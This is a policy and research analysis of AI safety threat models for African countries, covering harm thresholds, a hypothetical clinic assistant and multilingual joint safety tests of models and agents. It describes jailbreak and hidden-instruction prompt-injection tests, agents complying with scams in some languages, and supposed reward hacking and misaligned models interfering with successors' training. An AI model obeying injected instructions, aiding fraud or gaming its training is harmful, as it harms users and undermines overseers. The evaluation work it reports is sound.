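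These arguments are compatible, and which one matters more depends on the harm. The market trader could be refused a loan because of a simple scoring formula from twenty years ago, so a more capable model changes little. But a government that needs an officer to read each critic's messages can monitor only so many people, and an AI system that reads them all removes that limit. As a rough test, a ministry could ask whether a better model would make each harm on its own list of risks much worse. If it would, the ministry has a reason to follow what the labs are doing.

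The 2024 paper relies mostly on forecasts and comparisons with earlier technologies. On manipulation, for example, it combines surveys about trust in AI with research on education and belief in false information, but neither measures whether AI manipulates people more successfully in poorer countries. The paper's forecasts about capability have held up fairly well. OpenAI's Astra, for example, has already met the company's "Critical" cyber threshold. Whether the harms will fall more heavily on poorer countries is still largely untested.

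A government also has to consider what it can change. Kenya can decide which AI systems its hospitals buy and can require lenders to explain their decisions, but it has almost no say in what OpenAI trains. Abungu and colleagues concede that domestic rules may do little against software people can reach through the internet. They conclude that poorer countries should form coalitions and press the labs and Western governments while the technology is still developing. They also recommend expert groups devoted to highly capable AI. Both steps cost much less than a testing institute, so a government could take them and still spend most of its money on deployment risks.

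### Objecting to threat models that few governments use

Orembo and other African researchers object that outsiders decide which dangers count as AI safety issues. But most African governments have neither adopted the outsiders' threat models nor developed their own. Most have no AI strategy at all, and Iluobe and Selvan found little about frontier risks even among the governments that do.

The labs' threat models affect Kenya because the labs use them to decide which models to release. When Google or OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough, people in Nairobi can often use it soon afterwards, whatever their government thinks of the tests. Rejecting the labs' threat models wouldn't change that, and copying them into a national AI strategy would change little unless the country had people who could run the tests.

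The researchers do not simply accept or reject the labs' concerns. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) starts from the possibility of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human values, and argues that countries in the Global South can help govern that risk. Abungu also co-wrote the 2024 paper, Segun's agenda and the proposal by Ireri and colleagues for severe-risk tests that reflect African conditions. None of these researchers recommends that ministries ignore frontier risks altogether, though a ministry could use the criticism of imported threat models as an excuse to do so.

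## A proposal for severe-risk tests built on African conditions

In February 2026, Ireri and colleagues set out how evaluators could build frontier threat models around African conditions. Several of them work at the University of Cape Town's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. They share the labs' view that frontier models could cause disasters, but they think evaluators currently look for those disasters mainly in places with steady electricity and enough doctors. The paper defines severe harm, describes how to recognise it and recommends methods for finding it. The researchers tested no models and don't trace any one threat model from cause to victim, so their proposal is closer to a set of instructions than a finished threat model.

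### The portability gap

The portability gap is the difference between the conditions in which a model was tested and those in which people use it. The idea goes back to a 2019 paper by Selbst and colleagues, who warned of a "portability trap", in which software that works in one social setting does harm in another. They also described a "framing trap", in which testers check a system's answers but ignore the people, equipment and institutions around it.

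Ireri and colleagues illustrate the gap mainly with health care. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. A test that assumes steady power and a doctor to check the advice therefore doesn't match conditions in many African clinics. These figures are averages, and a private hospital in Nairobi may have more in common with one in London than with a rural clinic.

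Frontier models are already on their way into such clinics. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. One aim is to relieve staff shortages, so the tools will often be used in clinics with few staff to notice a mistake.

Failures can also spread from one service to another. Ireri and colleagues call a service inherently critical if people suffer directly when it stops, and externally critical if its failure brings down other services. Electricity is both, because a long power cut can harm people directly and also stop water pumps, phone masts and vaccine refrigerators.

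The position that frontier risks are the same everywhere is strongest for tests of whether a model can help design a dangerous virus, and weaker for tests whose results depend on who uses the model and the conditions around them. The health figures show that those conditions differ, but the paper gives no example of a frontier model that passed a lab's tests and then caused severe harm in Africa.

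One could object that African doctors also learn from research done elsewhere. Ireri and colleagues reply that doctors adapt as they treat local patients, while an AI system may not adapt without deliberate training and testing. Their reply is more convincing for a program that reads X-rays than for a language model, because a ministry can give a language model its national treatment guidelines. Someone would still have to check that the model follows them.

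### How much harm counts as severe

A severe-harm threshold is the number of deaths or amount of damage above which a framework or law counts a harm as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues compare this with a nearly identical definition in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023.

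Anthropic no longer uses that definition. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives no general figure for deaths or dollars. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves legal definitions to separate documents. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, its standard is an event at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions. OpenAI's figures may also change in the rewrite that Constantin reported.

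American state laws set much lower thresholds. California's SB 53 covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Ireri and colleagues cite 100 people for New York, which was correct for the 2025 version described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment has since replaced that text, and was signed on 27 March 2026 according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, and the law firm Davis Polk describes it as similar to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

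| Framework or law | People killed or seriously injured | Economic damage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Replaced by a definition without figures |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Under revision in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force |
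| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 text | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Replaced |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2026 text | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Ireri and colleagues' proposal | Thousands | 5% of a country's GDP | Proposal |

New York's law is narrower than these numbers suggest. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

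- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition doesn't specify where the victims must live. As worded, it would cover 51 deaths in Kenya from a chemical weapon made with a model's help, but probably not 5,000 deaths from bad medical advice.

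### What 5% of GDP would change

Ireri and colleagues replace the companies' dollar figure with 5% of a country's GDP because the same loss does far more damage to a small economy. They ask what a $200 billion AI disaster would do to Kenya or the United Kingdom. The table adds São Tomé and Príncipe, which has Africa's smallest economy.

| Country | GDP | $200 billion as a share of GDP | 5% of GDP |
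|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | 5.6% | $180 billion |
| Kenya | $130 billion | 154% | $6.5 billion |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | 243 times GDP | $41 million |

Kenya would lose more than a year's output. It has about $10 billion in foreign reserves, and Ireri and colleagues expect it would face a possible currency collapse and need a decades-long international bailout. Britain could borrow and recover much sooner. They assume Britain would spend all $175 billion of its reserves before borrowing the rest, which no government is likely to do, but the contrast with Kenya doesn't depend on that assumption.

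This is a fair criticism of the companies' figures, which count total damage. A cyberattack that cost fifty countries $200 billion would meet the threshold even if Kenya's share were small. But a disaster confined to Kenya could destroy a tenth of the country's annual output, or $13 billion, and still fall far below it.

The criticism is much weaker against the state laws. California and New York use a fixed threshold of $1 billion, which equals 5% of GDP in a $20 billion economy. The proposal's 5% rule is therefore stricter only in smaller economies, such as those of Rwanda and São Tomé. A cyberattack that did $3 billion of damage in Kenya would exceed the state threshold but not the proposal's, which would be $6.5 billion there.

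A fixed percentage also sets the threshold too high in very large economies. For the United States, 5% of GDP is well over $1 trillion, so a lab that applied the rule at home would disregard losses that OpenAI now counts as severe. A threshold of $1 billion or 5% of GDP, whichever is lower, would avoid both problems.

Ireri and colleagues propose counting thousands of deaths over months, or hundreds within weeks, as severe. They based the numbers on recent mass killings in Africa and set two thresholds to cover both slower and faster ones. In Côte d'Ivoire, at least 3,000 people died over five months after the 2010 election. In the Ethiopian town of Axum, attacks killed hundreds of civilians in about a day in 2020. The researchers don't adjust the thresholds for a country's size, although thousands of deaths would be a much larger share of the population in São Tomé than in Nigeria.

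They don't apply this consistently. Burundi's political crisis, another of their examples, killed an estimated 700 to 1,000 people within a year and so meets neither standard. The final definition they recommend to other evaluators mentions only thousands of people, perhaps by oversight, so anyone who copied it would leave out an attack like the one in Axum.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

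A threshold measures only the size of a disaster. To describe how one might happen, Ireri and colleagues use three terms from disaster research. A hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, and exposure is what the hazard can harm through that weakness. In the case of the five bank robbers, the hazard is a criminal group with a model that can hack, the vulnerability is the server that nobody has updated, and the exposure is the accounts and payments that depend on that server.

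Their main example is malaria. In 1955, the World Health Organization began a global campaign to eradicate the disease, largely by spraying insecticide. The campaign used much the same strategy everywhere and succeeded in many regions but failed in much of Africa. Ireri and colleagues argue that the hazard was the same everywhere, but African health systems were weaker and more people were at risk. Money went to eradication when clinics needed it to treat people already ill. In 2021, malaria was still the fourth most common cause of death in Africa, and it wasn't among the top five on any other continent.

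The comparison with AI is useful because a lab that measures only what its model can do is studying the hazard alone. But malaria specialists would probably object that the hazard differed too, since the main mosquitoes in tropical Africa are unusually good at spreading the disease. The paper also doesn't clearly separate vulnerability from exposure, as it mentions poor health services under both. An evaluator should distinguish them because they call for different remedies. For example, training nurses to question an AI system makes a clinic less vulnerable, while starting with ten clinics instead of a thousand reduces exposure.

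### Two tests that exclude slow harms

Ireri and colleagues add two more conditions for calling a risk severe, amplification and suddenness. Amplification means the harm would not have crossed the threshold without frontier AI. This resembles the "but-for" test that courts use to decide who caused an injury. Suddenness means the harm breaks with what came before and arrives too fast for people and governments to cope, so a thousand deaths spread over ten years would not qualify.

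Ireri and colleagues take their two tests from research on global catastrophes, but the tests closely resemble the conditions OpenAI uses to decide which capabilities to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

Many of the risks that Iluobe and Selvan found in African governments' strategies and speeches don't pass both tests. Losing outsourced office work could cost Kenya 5% of its GDP, but probably over several years. Biased lending and breaches of privacy can ruin people's lives without killing thousands at once. Most of the deployment harms that Orembo describes fail for the same reason. A cyberattack on a national payments system could pass both tests, as could false rumours that set off a massacre.

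The researchers acknowledge leaving out slow harms, which they say need different methods. That's a reasonable choice for a small team that can run only a few tests. It is riskier for a ministry, because officials may conclude that anything outside the definition of "severe" can wait. Segun and colleagues' agenda covers both immediate risks and remote, potentially catastrophic ones. A ministry that used only the severe-risk framework would drop most of the concerns in Kenya's AI strategy.

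Amplification is also hard to apply when a disaster has several causes. If patients die after a model gives bad advice during a power cut, either better advice or a generator might have saved them, so both causes pass the but-for test. Ireri and colleagues want the test to direct money to the main source of risk, but here it can't show whether the ministry should buy generators or a better model.

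They also concede that their framework isn't suited to new kinds of harm, because they start from past disasters and ask how frontier AI could make them worse.

### Choosing a method

The paper reviews four standard ways of building a threat model and adds a mixed method for countries in conflict.

Reference class forecasting starts with similar past events. To estimate the effects of an attack on mobile payments, an analyst would look at how long earlier payment failures lasted and what they cost, then adjust for what AI changes. For African conditions, the researchers suggest studying outbreaks of mass violence in which inflammatory messages spread faster than institutions could respond. The method needs only desk research, but it works badly when there are few precedents.

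Structured expert elicitation asks specialists for probabilities and gives more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. Ireri and colleagues propose that AI specialists, who may be abroad, estimate what models will be able to do, while African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts estimate the local consequences. If the AI specialists gave a 30% chance that a model will soon be able to run a certain attack, and Kenyan bankers gave a 10% chance that, if it could, someone would use the attack to stop national payments for a week, the combined estimate would be 3%. This estimate is meaningless if the two groups have different attacks in mind.

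Scenario planning involves imagining several plausible futures and checking whether a policy would work in each. Local people can take part in the workshops without computers or specialist knowledge. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system, what information each controller needs, and how a wrong or missing action could lead to harm.

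| Setting | Recommended method | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | Reference class forecasting and scenario planning | Both need mostly desk research |
| Poor internet access | Scenario planning | It can trace harm to people who are offline, for example through radio or text messages |
| Few technical experts | Structured expert elicitation | It combines AI expertise from elsewhere with local knowledge |
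| Weak state | STPA | It treats missing regulators and slow responses as part of the system |
| Armed conflict | Hybrid threat modelling, which combines several methods | It includes local grievances and armed groups |

Many countries fit several rows, and the advice for those rows can conflict. STPA takes a lot of work and depends on an analyst who knows the system well, yet the paper recommends it for weak states, which may have neither the money nor the analyst. Ireri and colleagues partly solve this by suggesting that researchers start with a less demanding assessment and do a deeper one only for risks that could cross the severity threshold.

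Some of the support for these recommendations is thin. For the strengths and weaknesses of STPA, the paper cites a 1974 US Army report on fault tree analysis, an older method. Its sources on hybrid threat modelling are pages on a security-training website. A better precedent is a 2020 study by Kaberuka and Johnson, who adapted a security version of STPA to health care in Rwanda.

For conflict zones, the researchers want tests of whether a model will write incitement that exploits local ethnic divisions or help someone plan an atrocity. Such misuse is no longer a remote possibility. The AI Incident Database's *Strengthening AI incident monitoring and reporting in Africa for global AI safety* cites a July 2026 report that Boko Haram, an armed group in the Lake Chad Basin, has used frontier models extensively.

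### A clinic assistant during a power cut

Suppose a health ministry puts an AI assistant in 1,000 rural clinics, each with one nurse. The nurse enters a patient's symptoms and test results on a tablet, and the assistant suggests a diagnosis and a dose. The assistant depends on a frontier model in a foreign data centre. A doctor in the nearest town advises on difficult cases by phone, and an official in the capital watches a map of reported fevers for signs of an outbreak. The clinics and numbers here are invented.

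An analyst using STPA would first name the outcome to prevent, such as a nurse sending home a patient with a dangerous infection. The analyst would then diagram who can influence or correct whom. The assistant influences the nurse, who treats the patient. The doctor can correct the nurse, and the official can send a team to a clinic that reports too many fevers.

Then a storm cuts power to 300 clinics for three days. The tablets have batteries, but the phone network comes and goes. The analyst would look for what goes wrong at each point of control:

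- The assistant receives the symptoms but not the laboratory result, and suggests malaria because most fevers in the area are malaria.
- The nurse has forty patients to see that day and accepts the suggestion.
- The doctor gets no calls and assumes that there are no difficult cases.
- The official sees fewer fevers on the map because the clinics can't report them.

The model has given a likely answer to an incomplete question, and the rest of the system has failed to catch the mistake. The hazard is a model that gives confident advice without the laboratory result. The clinics are vulnerable because they have no backup power or second clinician, and everyone who visits them during those three days is exposed.

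At forty patients a day each, the 300 clinics would see 36,000 people in three days. If the assistant gave dangerous advice in 1% of cases and the nurses caught half of it, 180 people would get the wrong treatment. If one in ten of them died, the 18 deaths would be a scandal but would fall below every threshold discussed above.

The deaths could reach the thousands if the assistant missed a contagious disease. Africa has more than 160 public health emergencies a year, most of them infectious diseases, according to Ireri and colleagues. Suppose 20 of the patients have a virus like Ebola, which can look like malaria at first. If the number of new infections doubled every two weeks, about 5,100 people would have caught the virus after 14 weeks. If half of them died, there would be about 2,500 deaths. But the power would have been back for three months by then, so the outbreak could grow that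 large only if the health service also missed it or failed to contain it.

This case might still fail the amplification test, because nurses without AI also mistake Ebola for malaria. The ministry would have to show that the nurses would have done better without the assistant. They might have, because 300 nurses working independently would make different mistakes and a few would probably raise the alarm, while 300 nurses following the same assistant could all make the same mistake. Putting one system in every clinic does create that danger, but a badly designed checklist on the same tablets could have the same effect, so it is doubtful that the disaster requires frontier AI.

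Testing the assistant would be fairly simple in principle. Evaluators could write 200 patient cases, including a few dangerous infections, and run each with complete information, with the laboratory result missing, and with a connection that drops halfway through. The last two versions are needed because a test that always supplied complete information would miss the problem. Evaluators could also vary the language, since a nurse may mix Swahili and English. They would count how often the assistant asks for the missing result or declines to suggest a dose. To check for amplification, they would have nurses work through the same cases with and without the assistant.

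Where local data are scarce, Ireri and colleagues suggest that frontier models could write some of the scenarios. A nurse should check them, because a model with little information about rural clinics may produce unrealistic ones. The researchers also recommend designs that stay safe when nobody is available to supervise. In this case, the tablet could stop suggesting doses and show the ministry's standard instructions whenever it can't retrieve a laboratory result.

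### Whether misalignment has an African form

Most of the paper is about AI making existing dangers worse. In misalignment, the danger comes from the model itself, which pursues goals people didn't intend. Ireri and colleagues ask whether misalignment could take a distinctly African form and conclude that it probably couldn't.

They reach this conclusion by examining each part of machine learning. Training adjusts a model to improve its score, and the mathematics is the same in every country, so a model trained anywhere may learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring, which is called reward hacking. African developers also use the same basic model designs as everyone else, with the same weaknesses. The data differ, because African languages, values and living conditions differ from those in Western datasets, but the researchers argue that all these datasets sample the same range of human behaviour.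 If a model behaves badly because it meets conditions that were rare in training, they count this as a general failure that African conditions exposed.

For example, developers might reward a clinic's AI assistant for keeping consultations short. In the clinics that supplied the training data, short consultations usually meant that patients had minor problems and got good care. In a crowded rural clinic, the assistant might hurry a nurse past the signs of a serious illness because it has learned to pursue speed, even where speed no longer goes along with good care. The same could happen in a crowded hospital in Britain.

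The argument is persuasive about mechanisms, but it doesn't settle whether Africa needs its own threat models. A threat model also includes the weaknesses that a hazard exploits and the people it harms, and the malaria example depends on differences in both. If malaria needed a different plan in Africa even though the researchers treat it as the same hazard there, a misaligned model might need one too. They come close to accepting this when they write that a mismatch between training and use may have more serious consequences in Africa.

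Their claim about a single range of human behaviour doesn't help much either. Even if it's true, a training set may contain too little data from rural Kenya for anyone to predict how the model will behave there.

Their own example isn't clearly misalignment, because the harmful goal belongs to a person who uses a model to design a toxic agent after its safeguards fail in some languages. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, supports the narrower point that evaluators can't judge a model's safety by testing it only in the world's dominant languages, but it tests deliberate attacks on models rather than misalignment.

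Anthropic's policy gives a different reason to think location matters little for now. Anthropic expects the most serious near-term danger from misaligned systems inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with evidence about their safety. Governments and other high-stakes users might face the problem later. If this is right, an African institute can't access the most dangerous systems, although a disaster that began inside one of those companies could affect every country.

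African tests would still be worth running because they might reveal failures that the labs have missed. Evaluators could also use them to check the argument by giving a model the same tasks in English and Swahili, with steady and interrupted connections. Finding the usual failures more often under African conditions would support the argument, while finding a kind of failure that never appeared elsewhere would count against it.

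### Whether a damage figure decides what labs test

Ireri and colleagues argue that a threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars makes the economic risks of most African countries "invisible to the evaluation process". That would be true only if the labs used the figure to choose their tests, but they mostly measure capability. OpenAI based Astra's "Critical" rating on the model's hacking ability, and Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons depends on how much a model can help someone make them. Neither test would change if the labs lowered the dollar threshold from $200 billion to $6.5 billion.

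The figure can matter earlier, when a company decides which dangers to track. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets all five of its conditions, including severity. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. Its newer governance framework, written for regulators, hasn't replaced this approach, as OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

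Lowering the threshold for severe harm probably wouldn't lead OpenAI to test the clinic assistant, because the imagined outbreak, which killed about 2,500 people, already meets the company's definition. OpenAI doesn't test the assistant because bad medical advice isn't among the dangers it tracks. New York's law has the same limitation, since its three routes to harm concern weapons, unsupervised crimes and loss of control. The law requires developers to publish a model's supported languages and intended uses, but it doesn't require separate test results for each language.

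Another of the paper's recommendations would do more for the clinic. Ireri and colleagues ask developers to test models under conditions common in the Global South and to work with African researchers who know those conditions. A lab could do this without changing its threshold.

A GDP-based threshold could change how cyberattacks on weak defences are assessed. OpenAI's higher cyber tiers assume reasonably well-defended targets. If the threshold were 5% of each country's GDP, the company would also have to consider what a model in the lowest tier could do to old, poorly protected systems in a small economy. In São Tomé, two thefts the size of the $20 million bank robbery would almost reach the threshold.

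## Singapore and the joint tests in several languages

Giving a model the same tasks in English and Swahili can show whether a safety result from one country holds in another. The International Network did this in 2025, with up to ten languages at a time. Singapore's AI safety institute ran most of the tests, although the country has no frontier lab.

### How Singapore came to lead

The joint tests mostly used open-weight models, which Singapore could download without asking a lab for access. Its institute already had Moonshot, a free program for running tests and recording results, and the staff to use it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, estimate that 12 of the 46 people credited in the report on the February 2025 exercise came from Singapore, and four from Kenya. By their count, only Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead all three of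 the Network's exercises and ran models in each.

The Singaporean government also wants testing to become an industry. According to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, helped launch a pilot that brings testing companies together with firms already using generative AI. One aim is to expand the market for outside testing in Singapore and abroad. The government's interest in testing is therefore probably as much about the products businesses buy as about catastrophes.

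In November and December 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, held a red-teaming challenge focused on the Asia-Pacific region. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report* calls the challenge the first of its kind to cover several cultures and languages. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the results at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (US-ASEAN Business Council, *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at the 2025 AI Action Summit*, 2025).

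Red teaming can find failures that nobody has listed, because people write their own prompts in their own languages. It doesn't produce a failure rate, since participants can keep trying until something works. In the joint tests, evaluators gave each model the same prompts in every language. That allows comparison between languages, but only for harms somebody had already thought of.

### What the first two exercises found

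In the November 2024 pilot, Singapore, Britain and the United States each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9% correct answers and the United States 96.4%, even though both gave the model the same worked examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to how each team's software picked out the final answer and how long it let the model's answers run. After Singapore corrected this, it measured 96.2%.

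The three institutes also got scores between 73% and 83% on a reading test. The United States, which had spent the most time improving its instructions to the model, got the highest. A government comparing published scores from two institutes could easily mistake a difference in software or instructions for a difference between models.

The United States also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

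The next exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards. Singapore ran it with Japan, while Britain led some cybersecurity tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safeguards). Members translated all or some of the prompts into nine languages, and Singapore tested two open-weight models with them, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. People who knew each language then graded the answers.

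The graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English, and most were slightly worse. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. Safeguards against jailbreaking were weakest, and at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, Korean and Swahili.

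In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within one category of harm. A Kenyan ministry would therefore have gained more by choosing the safer model than by switching from Swahili to English.

Some prompts lost their relevance when translated. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and one prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer did no harm there. Another prompt asked in Telugu, a language of southern India, about the family of a man in Yokohama, which people in Hyderabad are unlikely to ask about even if the prompt is translated well.

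### Testing agents for fraud and data leaks

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can plan a series of steps and use tools, for example to read files, send e-mails or transfer money. The Network published a summary in July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, later that year and reissued it in January 2026. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which each agent attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

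The tasks put the agents in three situations:

- In 93 tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. The agent passes only if it refuses outright.
- In 38 tasks, the user's request is harmless, but a file or web page that the agent opens contains hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it ignores them, and fails if it refuses the original request.
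- In 25 tasks, the request is harmless but vague or risky, such as sending a document to a person whose name matches several contacts. The agent passes if it asks which one or otherwise finishes the job safely.

Suppose someone asks a bank's assistant to summarise a customer's letter that contains an instruction to pay an invoice. The assistant passes if it summarises the letter and makes no payment. All the tools in the tests were simulated, so no money could move.

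Members translated the tasks and 132 tools into eight languages. The tools were harder to translate because they are software, and programmers in many countries write parts of their code in English. In Telugu, for instance, the translators wrote people's names in Telugu script. Some agents changed the names back into English letters, so the tool found no match and the task failed for a reason unrelated to safety.

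The report doesn't name the models. Agent A was a larger closed-weight model, and Agent B was a smaller open-weight one whose developer supports only three of the nine languages: English, French and Hindi. People graded every attempt from a full record of the agent's reasoning, tool use and final answer. Two other models, called judge models, graded the same records separately.

### Pass rates and their margin of error

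Agent A passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Agent B between about 14% and 35%. The table gives the languages for which Seah and colleagues report an overall figure. The Telugu figures are approximate.

| Language | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Swahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
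| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Telugu | 33% | 14% |

Agent A did best in English, but Agent B did better in French and Hindi. The gap between the two agents was larger than most gaps between languages. Both agents did much worse than the models in the February exercise, where the best result in any category was about 99%. This comparison is only suggestive because the two exercises used different models and tasks, but it is plausible that a model is harder to keep safe when it can take actions as well as talk.

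With 156 tasks, many of these differences could be due to chance. If an agent passes half its tasks, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 156, or 0.04. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 8 percentage points either way. For a gap between two languages, the margin would be about 11 points if the tasks were unrelated. It is probably somewhat smaller here because the agents did the same tasks in each language.

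Agent A's six-point drop from English to French or Swahili is therefore well within the margin, but its drop of about 25 points in Telugu is well outside it. Agent B did eleven points better in French than in English, which is borderline. With so many languages to compare, one or two gaps of that size could appear by chance.

Korea's institute compared results task by task, which gives a more sensitive test. Of the 239 pairs of English and Korean results that graders could mark as a pass or a fail, 59 differed, and in 50 of those the agent passed in English and failed in Korean. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split. Stricter graders in Korea could also produce one, although Korea's institute checked Singapore's grading of the English results too.

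The margin of error covers only random variation in which tasks were chosen and how an agent responded. It leaves out bad translations and differences between graders. The reported results also come from a single run in each language, so they can't show whether an agent fails a task every time or only occasionally. In the separate cybersecurity tests, each agent tried every task ten times, and about half the tasks in one benchmark produced both successes and failures.

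### What an overall pass rate hides

Agent A looks less safe in Swahili than in English when the three situations are separated, a difference that is barely visible when they are combined. The members' own analyses make this separation possible for several languages, including the five in the table. Some figures combine the members' separate rates for fraud and leaks.

| Language | Refused harmful requests | Ignored hidden instructions | Handled vague requests safely |
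|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49% | 66% | 68% |
| Japanese | 44% | 58% | 72% |
| Hindi | 41% | 61% | 56% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 31% | 39% | 68% |
| Swahili | 33% | 79% | 72% |

Agent A refused a third of harmful requests in Swahili, against about half in English. This 16-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce with 93 tasks. A better score on hidden instructions in Swahili offset most of the gap. Agent A resisted the hidden instructions in all 13 Swahili fraud tasks that contained them, but in only four of the same 13 tasks in English.

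An agent may resist hidden instructions without recognising the danger. Canada's institute found that both agents often failed to operate the tools in Farsi and so left harmful tasks half finished. It suspects that they also resisted some hidden instructions because they were less able to follow them in Farsi. The institute expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. If that is right, a good safety result for a weak agent in a low-resource language could be out of date as soon as the developer releases a more capable one.

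The agents were also sometimes less careful in one language than in another when given the same request. In one task, the agent had to impersonate a mobile phone company to deceive a customer. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu.

Adan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Peppin and colleagues for the finding that models produce more harmful content in low-resource languages, and a 2026 paper by Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru that documents gaps in safety datasets for African languages. The joint test's overall rates support Peppin's finding for Telugu but hardly for Swahili. Agent A's refusal rate in Swahili fits it better, since a lack of safety training in a language would mostly affect whether a model recognises a harmful request. But Agent A refused slightly fewer harmful requests in Mandarin, which isn't a low-resource language, so a shortage of data may not be the whole explanation.

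These results weaken the claim that frontier risks are the same everywhere, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Telugu. They don't provide a rule for predicting where a safeguard will fail. A government that wants to know whether safeguards work in its own language has to test the model it plans to use, and both agents tested here are now old enough that their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

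### How often judge models disagree with people

Having people read thousands of records is slow and expensive. A judge model can grade them much faster, which makes it attractive to a small institute, but its grades are useful only if they match those of careful people.

In the February 2025 exercise, the judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and at most 5% in Swahili. In these cases, the tested model had usually begun with a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge had accepted the warning. One prompt, for example, concerned a DNA test on a named person's hair. The answer recommended legal advice but also gave practical guidance, and the human grader rejected it.

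The judges did worse with agents. One judge's average rate of disagreement with human graders ranged from 15% to 36% across languages, and the other's from 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Australia's institute reported even higher rates for Mandarin Chinese, up to 65% on leak tasks, but attributed them partly to cases that the human graders couldn't classify, which the headline rates exclude.

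The less reliable judge supports only English, according to its developer. In one fraud task, both agents carried out the scam in English and in Telugu, but that judge marked the English attempt as a failure and the Telugu attempt as a pass.

Judges were usually more lenient than people, but not always. Japan's institute compared one judge with human graders on one agent's English results. Converted from percentages to numbers of tasks, the comparison looks like this:

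| Situation | Tasks | Passed by people | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Hidden instructions | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Vague or risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All tasks | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge was too lenient with harmful requests and too strict about hidden instructions, but the totals are identical because these mistakes cancelled out. An evaluator who compared only the totals would have missed both problems. With a different agent, the same judge might produce a total that is far too high or too low.

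Canada's institute also tried a cheaper safeguard, a small model that screens requests before they reach the agent. It flagged 99% of the Telugu fraud prompts and 96.5% of those about sensitive information. This could help a bank whose agent is unreliable in Telugu. But the institute doesn't report how often the model flagged harmless requests, so the bank couldn't tell how many ordinary customers it would turn away.

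### Who decided what to test

Seah and colleagues chose fraud and leaks after looking at research on agents and at common problems in actual use. Both are closer to African governments' concerns than biological weapons are.

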